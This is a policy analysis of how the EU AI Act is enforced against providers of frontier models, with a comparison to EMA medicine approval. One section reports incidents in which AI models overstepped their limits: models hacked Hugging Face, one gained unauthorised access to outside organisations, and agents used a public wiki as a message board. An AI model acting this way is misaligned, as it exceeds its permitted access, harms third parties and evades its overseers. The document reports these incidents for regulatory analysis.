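The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, either by choosing members of the scientific panel directly or by drawing on a standing list. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically exclude an expert. If they did, the people best qualified to test a frontier model would probably be ruled out, because the Code of Practice tells providers to hire outside evaluators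 and those people have probably worked for a frontier developer in the past year.

A provider can object to an expert, but its objection is a ground for ending the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This strict standard stops a provider from delaying a test by challenging one expert after another.

### Keeping a model off the market

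Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. Once the provider has received the findings, it can see the Commission's file, but only its outside lawyers and technical experts get the unredacted documents. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

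This procedure is too slow for a model that might soon cause serious harm. The implementing regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures, including a ban on making the model available, before it opens proceedings. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds on a first look at the evidence (a prima facie finding) that the provider has infringed the Act.

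The second condition could stop the Commission from using this power against an urgent danger. Suppose a provider has done every evaluation the Act requires and published nothing false, and a user then discovers that the model can disable hospital equipment. It isn't obvious that the provider has infringed the Act. The Commission might argue that the provider failed to assess or mitigate the risk properly. Otherwise it would have to rely on Article 93, which allows it to restrict a model where "necessary and appropriate" and doesn't mention an infringement.

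The interim power may also be open to challenge. It doesn't appear in Article 93. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, based on its power to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. An implementing act can't add essential rules to the law it implements, and a provider could argue that a ban on selling its main product is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out how to do this quickly. That reply is reasonable, but it would help the provider in court that the regulation sets no maximum duration for an interim ban and doesn't expressly require the Commission to hear the provider first.

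The Act's preamble gives providers facing ordinary measures under Article 93 the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, in a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, notes that the request was less simple than its title suggests. The title probably comes from EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer a simple request but not a formal decision. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, but in practice the Commission seems to proceed in two steps. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with a second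 one, after which the company risks a fine.

There were really two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. The Commission chose companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. The other went to an undisclosed number of providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that it asked:

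- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office did not send this set of requests to every leading provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. So the companies with the most dangerous models may have been the least likely to get a formal request. This is defensible if the dialogue was producing good answers. But a provider can be fined for a misleading answer to a request under Article 91, and the Act has no equivalent penalty for a misleading remark in an informal meeting.

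### Models that escaped their tests

By then, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Later, on 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and on 11 September researchers described a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

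The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the Graz incident, but wouldn't say when it received the report. Cornelißen points out that the date matters because of the duty to report without undue delay. OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported late. It is also debatable whether agents posting on a wiki amount to a serious incident.

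On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for the providers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen believes this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

On 14 October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office had found them insufficient. It isn't clear whether the two companies had also been among the recipients in August. In November the Commission asked them for further details, using questions the scientific panel had contributed to.

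As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93, an interim ban or a fine. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but apparently with the companies' agreement. The civil society groups behind the November open letter want the Commission to follow its questions with every later step, up to removal from the market and fines, according to Uuk.

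Four months is not long for an investigation of this kind. The Commission has reason to start by asking questions, because without good evidence it could lose its first big case in court. But the companies could change their models several times while the Commission gathers facts about the old ones.

### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act doesn't apply to models being tested. If they are right, the Commission has no authority over much of what happened in the incidents.

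Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exclusion. On this narrow reading, a model that escapes from a laboratory isn't yet legally a general-purpose AI model. Its developer may be liable under other laws, such as those on hacking, but the AI Act doesn't apply until the developer releases the model.

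The European Commission reads the Act more broadly. In its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts at the large pre-training run, and the Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout. The Act's text supports this reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 requires notice in advance. Those provisions would do very little if the Act didn't apply before release. The broad reading also fits the purpose of the rules, because a safety evaluation comes too late if it starts on release day.

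Under a possible compromise between the two readings, the duties would cover the development period but bind a company only once it releases the model. The Commission could then examine how the provider had handled the risks during training. If a model escaped in July, the provider would have to answer for the escape if it put the model on sale in September, but not if it scrapped the model in August. This reading gives both articles some effect, but it would let the Commission act only after the most dangerous tests were over, and it is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify.

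The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission might argue that a model that has reached the internet is no longer in a laboratory. That argument probably wouldn't work, because nobody intended the hacks and the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose.

| Situation | Narrow reading | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model is on the EU market | The Act applies | The Act applies |
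| The company is training or testing a model for release in the EU | It applies only after release | It applies during development |
| The company uses the model only internally and plans no release | It doesn't apply | It probably doesn't apply |

The Commission may be able to avoid some of this dispute. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If that version was already available in the EU, the exclusion for testing before release wouldn't cover it, even though the escape happened in an internal test. The other model may be a harder case. The hack also took place days before the Commission's power to impose fines began, so OpenAI could object to a fine for the escape itself. The Commission could more easily fine OpenAI for failing to fix the underlying problem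 after 2 August.

The AI Office also doesn't need to win the dispute before it asks questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have other models on the EU market and must protect those models and manage their risks. How a company contains the models it is testing is good evidence of how seriously it takes those duties. The dispute will matter much more if the Commission wants to restrict a model or fine its provider.

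### Training runs and internal models

In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release. That seems right under the Commission's own reading of the Act if a company intends to sell the model in the EU, but it is wrong under the narrow reading.

Even on the broad reading, none of the four powers expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run. The restrictions in Article 93 concern the market, and a company that hasn't released its model has nothing to withdraw. The closest power is the one to require safeguards after an evaluation raises serious concern. A pause in training could count as a safeguard, and the implementing regulation doesn't limit interim measures to bans on release. But a provider told to halt a run costing hundreds of millions of euros would surely go to court with a good case. Providers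 that signed the Code of Practice have promised to stop developing a model if they find its risks unacceptable, so the Commission would do better to hold them to that promise.

The Act is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider comes under the Act only if it places its model on the EU market, either on its own or inside one of its products. A company that runs an unreleased model behind its public chatbot, for example to check the answers, has therefore arguably placed it on the market, while a company that uses the model only for its own AI research has not.

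The Act's preamble is less clear. Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could cite that sentence to claim authority over internal models, but it would be a weak basis for a fine because it appears only in a recital.

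This gap could matter more if companies keep their best models internal for longer. An internal model can escape or sabotage research just as a public one can, and it has no customers to notice a problem.

### About 40 people

The AI Office employed more than 140 people in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and the safety unit was still reported to have about 40 in September. These figures may describe slightly different groups, but they don't suggest that the Office grew much as its powers took effect.

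By a rough calculation, testing every model once a year would take about four-fifths of the unit's time, leaving little for notifications, rebuttals, model reports and incidents. Suppose three people spend 20 working days testing a model for each of the Code's four main risks. That comes to 240 days of work per model, or 7,200 days for 30 models, about the number that one outside count put above the compute threshold in May. Forty people working 220 days a year have 8,800 days.

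The Office doesn't have to test every model, and many of the 30 are no longer near the frontier. It can use outside experts and ENISA. But it needs enough skilled staff to notice when a provider's account doesn't make sense, and that work is hard to delegate to contractors who examine one model for a few weeks.

A small staff can do more if outside evaluators are placed inside the companies. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold an online workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission is asking participants, among other things, whether that access should cover internal-only models, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, who should grade their qualifications, and when a provider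 may redact or delay what the evaluators publish.

Such evaluators would see far more than a company chooses to put in its model report. They might notice that it had repeated a test until it got a convenient score. But over months they could come to share the company's assumptions, which is presumably why the Commission raises the possibility of rotation and cooling-off periods.

The Commission could probably appoint embedded evaluators as its own experts under Article 92, since its regulation already allows employee-level access. But an Article 92 evaluation concerns a particular model and needs one of the two legal grounds, so the article would be a poor basis for a permanent presence. Evaluators would most likely need a company's consent to evaluate models it never plans to release.

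## Applying the rules to developers outside the EU

Most developers of frontier models are American or Chinese, so the systemic-risk rules would achieve little if they bound only European companies. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). It also applies regardless of where the provider trained the model.

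The Act's territorial scope is wider for AI systems than for models. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the Act has no equivalent rule for models. Suppose a consultancy in New York uses a model sold only in the US to write a report for a client in Milan. The consultancy's AI system may come under the Act, but the report doesn't make the model's developer subject to the systemic-risk duties.

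### What counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. A company can provide the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), a cloud service, a software library, a public download site or a physical copy. It can also copy the model onto a customer's servers, or offer a chatbot or mobile app that contains it. The last example is internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

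Supplying a model to one customer in the EU seems to be enough for the Act to apply to a developer based elsewhere, as long as the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its cloud service would struggle to argue that this is not commercial, though a university that publishes a research model might have a stronger case.

Things get harder when several companies are involved.

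| What happens | Who is the model's provider? |
|---|---|
| A company has another firm develop a model and sells it under its own name | The company that sells it |
| A developer uploads a model to a site that someone else runs | The developer |
| A consortium releases a model that several members built | Usually the coordinator, sometimes the consortium |
| A US developer supplies a Brazilian app maker, which sells its app in the EU | The US developer |
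| The same, but the developer has clearly ruled out any use in the EU | The Brazilian app maker |

In the Brazilian example, the US developer may never have dealt with a European customer. The European Commission still treats the model as placed on the EU market once the app arrives there, because it wants every model used in the EU to comply with the Act. To avoid this, the developer has to exclude distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products.

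The developer could contest the Commission's reading in court. A provider is legally someone who places a model on the market, and the developer could argue that the app maker did that. The Act's preamble covers a company that builds its own model into its own product, which is a different situation. However, the Commission's reading does stop a developer from disclaiming all responsibility by selling through a friendly company abroad.

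If the developer excludes the EU, the app maker takes on the duties for a model it didn't train and perhaps can't inspect. It could hardly evaluate a systemic-risk model properly through an ordinary customer account, so it would probably have to switch models or stay out of the EU.

### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market. Friedl (2025) notes that several other EU laws have similar requirements, including those on data protection, online services and medical devices.

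The text of Article 54 on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the representative four tasks:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its duties, including the systemic-risk duties if they apply;
- keep the documentation available for ten years after the model's release, along with the provider's contact details;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to verify compliance, on a reasoned request;
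- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model.

The mandate must also allow the authorities to deal with the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) points out that the mandate has to cover every task the Act assigns, so a provider can't hire a representative only to forward correspondence.

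If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The AI Office could therefore learn of violations from the representative, but the provider pays the representative and supplies nearly everything it knows. A representative in Dublin can confirm that a safety evaluation exists, but would find it much harder to tell whether testers in San Francisco tried hard enough. If the representative resigns, the AI Office also loses its European contact for the provider just as a dispute begins.

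The representative's liability is limited. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine model providers but doesn't mention their representatives, so the Commission can't make a representative pay the provider's fines. By contrast, the EU's law on medical devices can make a representative jointly liable for a defective device if the manufacturer hasn't met its obligations. A model provider's representative could still face a claim under its contract, and a firm whose business is representing providers has a reputation to protect. However, Article 54 doesn't require the representative to hold any assets.

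Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative if the licence allows anyone to use, change and share the model and the provider publishes its parameters, architecture and usage information. This exception doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. If the Commission designates an open-source model after its release, the provider can no longer appoint a representative before placing it on the market. It presumably has to appoint one promptly, but Article 54 sets no deadline.

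### A US company that sells API access

Suppose a US company trains a model in Texas with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and opens its API to European customers on 1 March 2027. All the duties in Chapter V apply. The company should have notified the Commission before training, and it needs a representative by the end of February.

The Commission could use all its powers against this company, from requests for information to a ban. It couldn't send officials into the data centre in Texas, so it would need the company to provide remote access and could fine it for refusing. American courts generally don't enforce foreign governments' fines, so the Commission would have to collect from the company's European subsidiary or other EU assets, which most large American developers have.

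The size of the possible fine may matter more to companies with little European business. For a large company, the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, which exceeds a year of EU revenue if the EU brings in less than 3% of that turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is €15 million, which can be an even larger multiple of their EU revenue. A company that earns €2 million a year in the EU would risk losing more than seven years of that revenue, and might reasonably decide not to sell there.

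### A Chinese company that publishes open weights

Suppose a company in Hangzhou with no EU office uploads an open-source model to a public download site. The model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 5 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^13). The company is the provider, the upload places the model on the EU market, and the systemic-risk duties apply. Because the model is above the compute threshold, the company can't rely on the open-source exception and must appoint a representative.

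If the company in Hangzhou ignores the rules, the Commission can impose a fine, which it will probably never collect. It can also require the company to withdraw the model under Article 93, but that article applies to providers, so the Commission can't use it against the operator of the download site. The site might remove the model voluntarily, but European companies that had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

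Those companies wouldn't inherit the missing duties either. A bank in Frankfurt that runs the unmodified model is not its provider, so nobody the Commission could easily enforce the rules against would be responsible for evaluating it. European users of a more careful developer's models could be worse off. Tencent, for example, has published some of its Hunyuan models under a licence that doesn't apply in the EU. Under the Commission's approach, a foreign company that built such a model into a product and sold it in Europe could become the model's provider. It is unclear whether a licence clause is enough when anyone in Europe can still download the files.

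The Commission has more influence if the developer also sells something in Europe. A ban on a paid cloud service would cost the developer money, and a public finding that its model breaks the Act could put off customers such as banks and manufacturers. A developer that only gives its model away has much less to lose.

### A company that withholds its model

A company can avoid the duties by keeping its model out of the EU, however capable the model is. If it blocks customers in the EU and forbids other companies to use the model in products for the EU, it isn't placing the model on the EU market, so the Commission has no duties to enforce. A few customers getting around the block with a VPN probably wouldn't change this.

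Withholding a model only partially from the EU is less likely to keep it outside the Act. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Europeans waited 71 days for the chatbot, but European developers could use the model through the API immediately, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Under the current rules, the API alone would bring such a model under the Act. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 denied European companies the right to use its multimodal models directly, but let Europeans use products that contained them. These terms seem to allow too much access to count as a clear exclusion from the EU market.

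Offering a model only to selected customers doesn't keep it outside the Act's scope either. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and said it was also contacting member states. OpenAI's negotiator, the former British finance minister George Osborne, said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). If a company supplies a model to a European utility for this purpose as part of its business, it has probably placed the model on the market, even if the public can't use it.

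Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies should not assume models they keep in-house are out of scope, because the Act also covers some internal uses.

### How foreign companies have responded

In July 2025, around the time the guidelines came out, Meta announced that it would not sign the Code of Practice (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta did sign the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

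Meta's newest models will show whether a company that refuses the Code can still satisfy the Act. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties in Europe depend on whether it publishes the model's weights. That would matter for an ordinary model, but Muse Wonder is very likely above the compute threshold, where the open-source exemptions end, so Meta would owe the same documentation and evaluations either way.

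Muse Wonder also powers the paid version of Meta's Muse agent. Vegvari (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* that the agent launched in September and began reaching the EU on 7 December, after the US and Canada. If the European version includes the paid tier, Meta has placed Muse Wonder on the EU market through its own product.

xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, complained that the Code's copyright provisions were overreach. It has nevertheless published the required summary of Grok's training data. The summary doesn't mention any measures to remove child sexual abuse material, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an audit by a research group in Dublin. The same audit found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the more prominent GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had signed the whole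 Code. A signature is therefore a weak guide to whether a company does what it promised.

No Chinese model developer signed the labelling code, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article says that companies that stay out of the EU's codes face higher compliance costs and have no say in the rules, but that signing up and expanding in Europe might prompt Beijing to restrict exports of their best models' weights.

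Huxiu also claims that the systemic-risk duties automatically apply to developers of leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters. The Act contains no such test. A model that uses all 70 billion parameters for every token would pass the compute threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens. A developer that relied on the parameter count could easily conclude wrongly that the duties apply to it, or that they don't.

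European companies are adopting Chinese models, partly because they are cheap. The Estonian company Floxy reportedly cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. Having European customers gives Alibaba a reason to comply with the Act, and a ban on a popular Chinese model would hurt the European companies that depend on it.

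### Are the rules keeping models out of Europe?

Critics often argue that EU rules deprive Europeans of the best models. Some European policymakers have instead suspected companies of delaying launches to make the rules look bad, the think tank CEPA reported. The companies say they are being prudent, and cite privacy and competition laws as well as the AI Act.

The best data come from GovAI, a research centre that examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU. Of 68 delays and non-releases in the data, the researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power.

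Most of the regulatory problems arose under data protection law, especially over training on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, and none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release from the EU in the first five months of 2026. This is good evidence that the Act was not yet keeping models out of the EU, but the data end before the Commission could impose fines. The cases also rest on public sources, and a company may have its own reasons for blaming a regulator.

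The US government has since interrupted Europe's access to American AI models more abruptly than any EU rule has. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. At the G7 summit that month, French president Emmanuel Macron warned in front of Donald Trump that a power to switch models off overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as their European customers.

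### Pressure from Washington

American officials have opposed the EU's approach since the start of Trump's second term. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. That spring the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice.

US trade threats have been broader. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminate against American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. That December the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral AI, Europe's best-known model developer. The main grievances were digital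 taxes and the laws on online platforms, but a large fine under the AI Act could easily become another grievance.

Some Americans also suspect that the EU wants to help its own companies, and the Commission sometimes makes that easier to believe. *Reading Between the Lines*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding for providers outside the EU, describes a Commission-published report on AI in the public sector that treats reliance on foreign AI as a threat to democratic governance. An American company facing a designation would surely quote that report.

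The EU has made no concessions on the systemic-risk duties, which the Omnibus left unchanged. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules and seeking an international agreement. She argues that good regulation helps innovation by building trust, according to a Politico report summarised by Uuk.

Pressure could still affect how the Commission uses its discretion. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, given the possible economic and geopolitical costs. Critics of the compute threshold tend to overlook one advantage, which is that no official has to single out an American company, because any model above the threshold is classified automatically. To designate a model below the threshold, or to impose a ban, the Commission would have to choose a target and defend the choice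 in Washington. It has at least been willing to question OpenAI and Anthropic formally.

### Do EU rules become global rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the market. A company that can't afford to lose European customers complies with the EU's standard, then applies it everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The EU's data protection law is the usual example.

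Some of the AI Act's duties seem likely to have effects outside the EU. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before a European release has also tested it for its American customers, and it can't protect the model's weights from theft only in Europe. Other duties, such as filing a model report or appointing a representative, are easy to confine to the EU. A company can also restrict particular features for European users only.

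Most leading American developers have signed the Code, which is some evidence of the EU's influence. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their own safety frameworks by mid-2024, a year before the Code existed. The Code's drafters borrowed much of their approach from the companies, so the similarity between the Code and the companies' current practices doesn't show that the EU caused those practices.

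*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a common baseline emerging in American and foreign laws on frontier AI, which require developers to write a safety framework, disclose it, and assess and reduce severe risks. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish their safety protocols, according to eTrade for all, a partnership led by the UN's trade agency. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. California may have learned from the EU, but both could also have drawn on what companies were already doing. Either way, such laws make it less costly for American developers to comply with the EU's rules.

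*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) supports the sceptical view. It found that AI companies still used the language of EU data protection law in their privacy policies worldwide, but only Mistral referred explicitly to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. It also cites a legal commentary that calls the Act's supposed global reach a "Brussels Mirage", and notes that few countries have copied the EU's regime. That is a fair point about foreign legislation, but the study is weaker evidence about the companies, because the systemic-risk duties concern evaluation and security, which a privacy policy has little reason to mention. The study also appeared only three months after those duties began.

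So far the EU has probably had more effect on what American companies document and report than on which models they build. Chinese developers are harder to influence. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a future in which open-source developers gradually release models more responsibly to protect their reputations and access to markets, and Europe uses its trade leverage to shape how they do so. That is plausible for Alibaba, which has Siemens as a customer, but much less plausible for a developer that earns nothing in Europe and whose models Europeans will download anyway.

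## How the European Medicines Agency divides a similar decision

The EU is much stricter with foreign drug companies than with foreign AI developers. The holder of a medicine's authorisation must be established in the EU, so a company outside it can't simply appoint a representative. The Commission must also approve most new medicines before they can be sold there. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out this centralised authorisation procedure. The company applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a committee of experts gives an opinion, and the Commission decides.

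The Commission makes the final decision on both medicines and AI models, but it leaves the scientific assessment of a medicine to the EMA's committee, which considers whether the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. A designation under the AI Act settles only whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, regardless of the model's benefits.

### Which medicines need EU approval

Article 3 of the regulation bans the sale of any medicine listed in its annex unless the EU has authorised it. The annex includes medicines made with biotechnology, gene and cell therapies, medicines for rare diseases, and new substances for treating cancer, diabetes, HIV and neurodegenerative diseases. According to the regulation's preamble, reproduced by EU Monitor, legislators made EU authorisation compulsory for high-technology medicines to maintain a high level of scientific evaluation and preserve patients'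 confidence.

Companies can also choose the procedure for other medicines if the active substance is new to the EU or the medicine is a significant innovation. A company can usually tell from the annex whether it needs EU approval, much as an AI developer can tell from its training compute whether it must notify the Commission.

### From application to decision

The company submits a file with the results of its laboratory tests and clinical trials. Two members of the EMA's committee for human medicines, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, lead the assessment. They normally come from different countries' medicines agencies, and their teams write separate reports, as EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* explains. Peer reviewers check the reasoning in both. A separate safety committee appoints its own pair to assess how the company plans to manage risks once the medicine is on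 sale.

The assessors then merge their views into one report, and by day 120 the committee adopts a list of questions for the company. The clock stops, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers. By day 180 the committee has assessed the answers and usually has more questions, so the clock stops again for about a month. The committee adopts its opinion by day 210. If the members can't agree, the majority decides, and the EMA publishes the dissenting opinions with the dissenters' names. The 210 days don't include the clock stops, so the whole assessment takes about a year.

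Besides reviewing the company's file, the committee can ask an official laboratory to test the medicine and can order an unannounced inspection of the factory.

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from receiving the opinion to explain its grounds. The committee then appoints a new rapporteur and co-rapporteur and has another 60 days to re-examine the opinion. The company can't submit new evidence at this stage.

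The EMA's opinion doesn't bind the Commission, but if the Commission's draft decision differs from it, the Commission must explain why in detail. Member states have 22 days to comment on the draft. If a comment raises an important new scientific question, the application goes back to the EMA. Otherwise a standing committee of member state representatives gives its opinion, and the Commission makes a final decision within 15 days. This stage should take 67 days, including 15 for the EMA to send its opinion and 15 for the Commission to prepare a draft. A refusal bans the medicine throughout the EU.

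### What the new pharmaceutical law changes

The European Parliament approved a reform of these rules on 25 November 2026, and the EU published it on 3 December as Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a note from EPTRI, a network for research on children's medicines. The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, but most of it applies only from December 2028.

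The reform shortens the scientific assessment from 210 days to 180. It also reduces the EMA's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, which the EMA expects to make the shorter assessment possible. If the pauses while the company answers questions ("clock stops") and the Commission's stage stay as long as they are now, the full procedure will shrink from about 400 days to about 370. The gain is modest because those pauses and the steps after the opinion take up much of the time.

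The current rules limit a new authorisation to five years, after which the EMA reassesses the medicine before renewal. The political deal behind the reform removed that default limit, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026) reports that from 23 December 2026, regulators can also use controlled test environments for innovative products that the ordinary rules couldn't accommodate.

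### Lecanemab, from refusal to approval

The case of lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) shows what happens when experts and governments disagree. The Japanese company Eisai developed this antibody to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The main trial compared it with a placebo in about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's. After 18 months, patients on lecanemab had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms, and patients on the placebo by 1.66.

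On 25 July 2024 the EMA's committee recommended refusing authorisation. It considered the 0.45-point difference too small to outweigh the risk of sometimes serious swelling and bleeding in the brain.

Eisai asked for a re-examination. The risk was highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, so the committee considered the results without them. Among the remaining patients on lecanemab, 8.9% had brain swelling, compared with 12.6% of all patients on the drug. The benefit was also slightly larger, at 0.53 points. On 14 November 2024 the committee recommended authorisation for people with one copy of the variant or none, with regular brain scans and a controlled access programme.

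In January 2025 the Commission sent the case back and asked whether safety information that had emerged since November changed the opinion, and whether the instructions for limiting the risks were clear enough. At the end of February the committee answered that its opinion did not need to change.

The member states then failed to reach a qualified majority for or against authorisation, which requires at least 55% of countries representing at least 65% of the population. Because the decision concerned human health, the Commission couldn't adopt it after the standing committee deadlocked, so it took the draft to an appeal committee, which also deadlocked in late March. The Commission was then free to decide, and it authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025.

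| Stage | What it added | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, to 25 July 2024 | A judgement that the benefit was too small for the risk | About 18 months |
| Re-examination, to 14 November 2024 | A narrower group of patients, with less risk | 112 days |
| The Commission's questions, to the end of February 2025 | A check of newer safety information, which changed nothing | About 15 weeks |
| Votes and decision, to 15 April 2025 | A binding decision, after two deadlocks | About 7 weeks |

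The re-examination was clearly worthwhile, because it turned a refusal into a narrower approval without a new trial. The value of the later steps is harder to judge. The stage between the opinion and the decision took 152 days instead of the usual 67, and the medicine's conditions ended up much as the committee had proposed. But nobody could have known in advance that the newer safety information would change nothing, and the deadlock showed that governments were still divided after the scientists had answered.

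Lecanemab is only for early Alzheimer's, so some people's disease will have progressed too far for treatment while they waited for the EU to authorise it. Americans had been able to get it since January 2023, 27 months earlier.

### The two procedures compared

| | New medicine | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence? | The company, in trials that authorities and ethics committees approve in advance | The provider, mostly in tests it designs itself |
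| Who assesses it? | Two national teams separately, then a committee with members from every EU country | The AI Office, which can appoint outside experts |
| Who decides? | The Commission, after a vote by member states | The Commission, without a vote |
| Who can object before the decision? | The company, through a re-examination, and member states, through comments and votes | The provider |
| Who can go to court afterwards? | The company and member states | The provider and member states |
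| Does the product wait? | Yes | No |
| What does the law require officials to publish? | The assessment report, or the reasons for a refusal | A list of systemic-risk models |

The most important difference is that a medicine stays off the market until the Commission approves it. The provider of an AI model above the compute threshold has duties to meet, but it can release the model without waiting for the Commission to answer its notification or agree that it has met those duties.

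A drug company therefore gains more by cooperating than an AI provider does. While the EMA's clock is stopped, the drug company earns nothing from the medicine in the EU, so it has a strong reason to answer quickly and completely. An AI provider that takes two months to answer the AI Office keeps selling its model in the meantime. The threat of a fine gives the provider some reason to answer sooner, but only if the Commission is willing to impose one.

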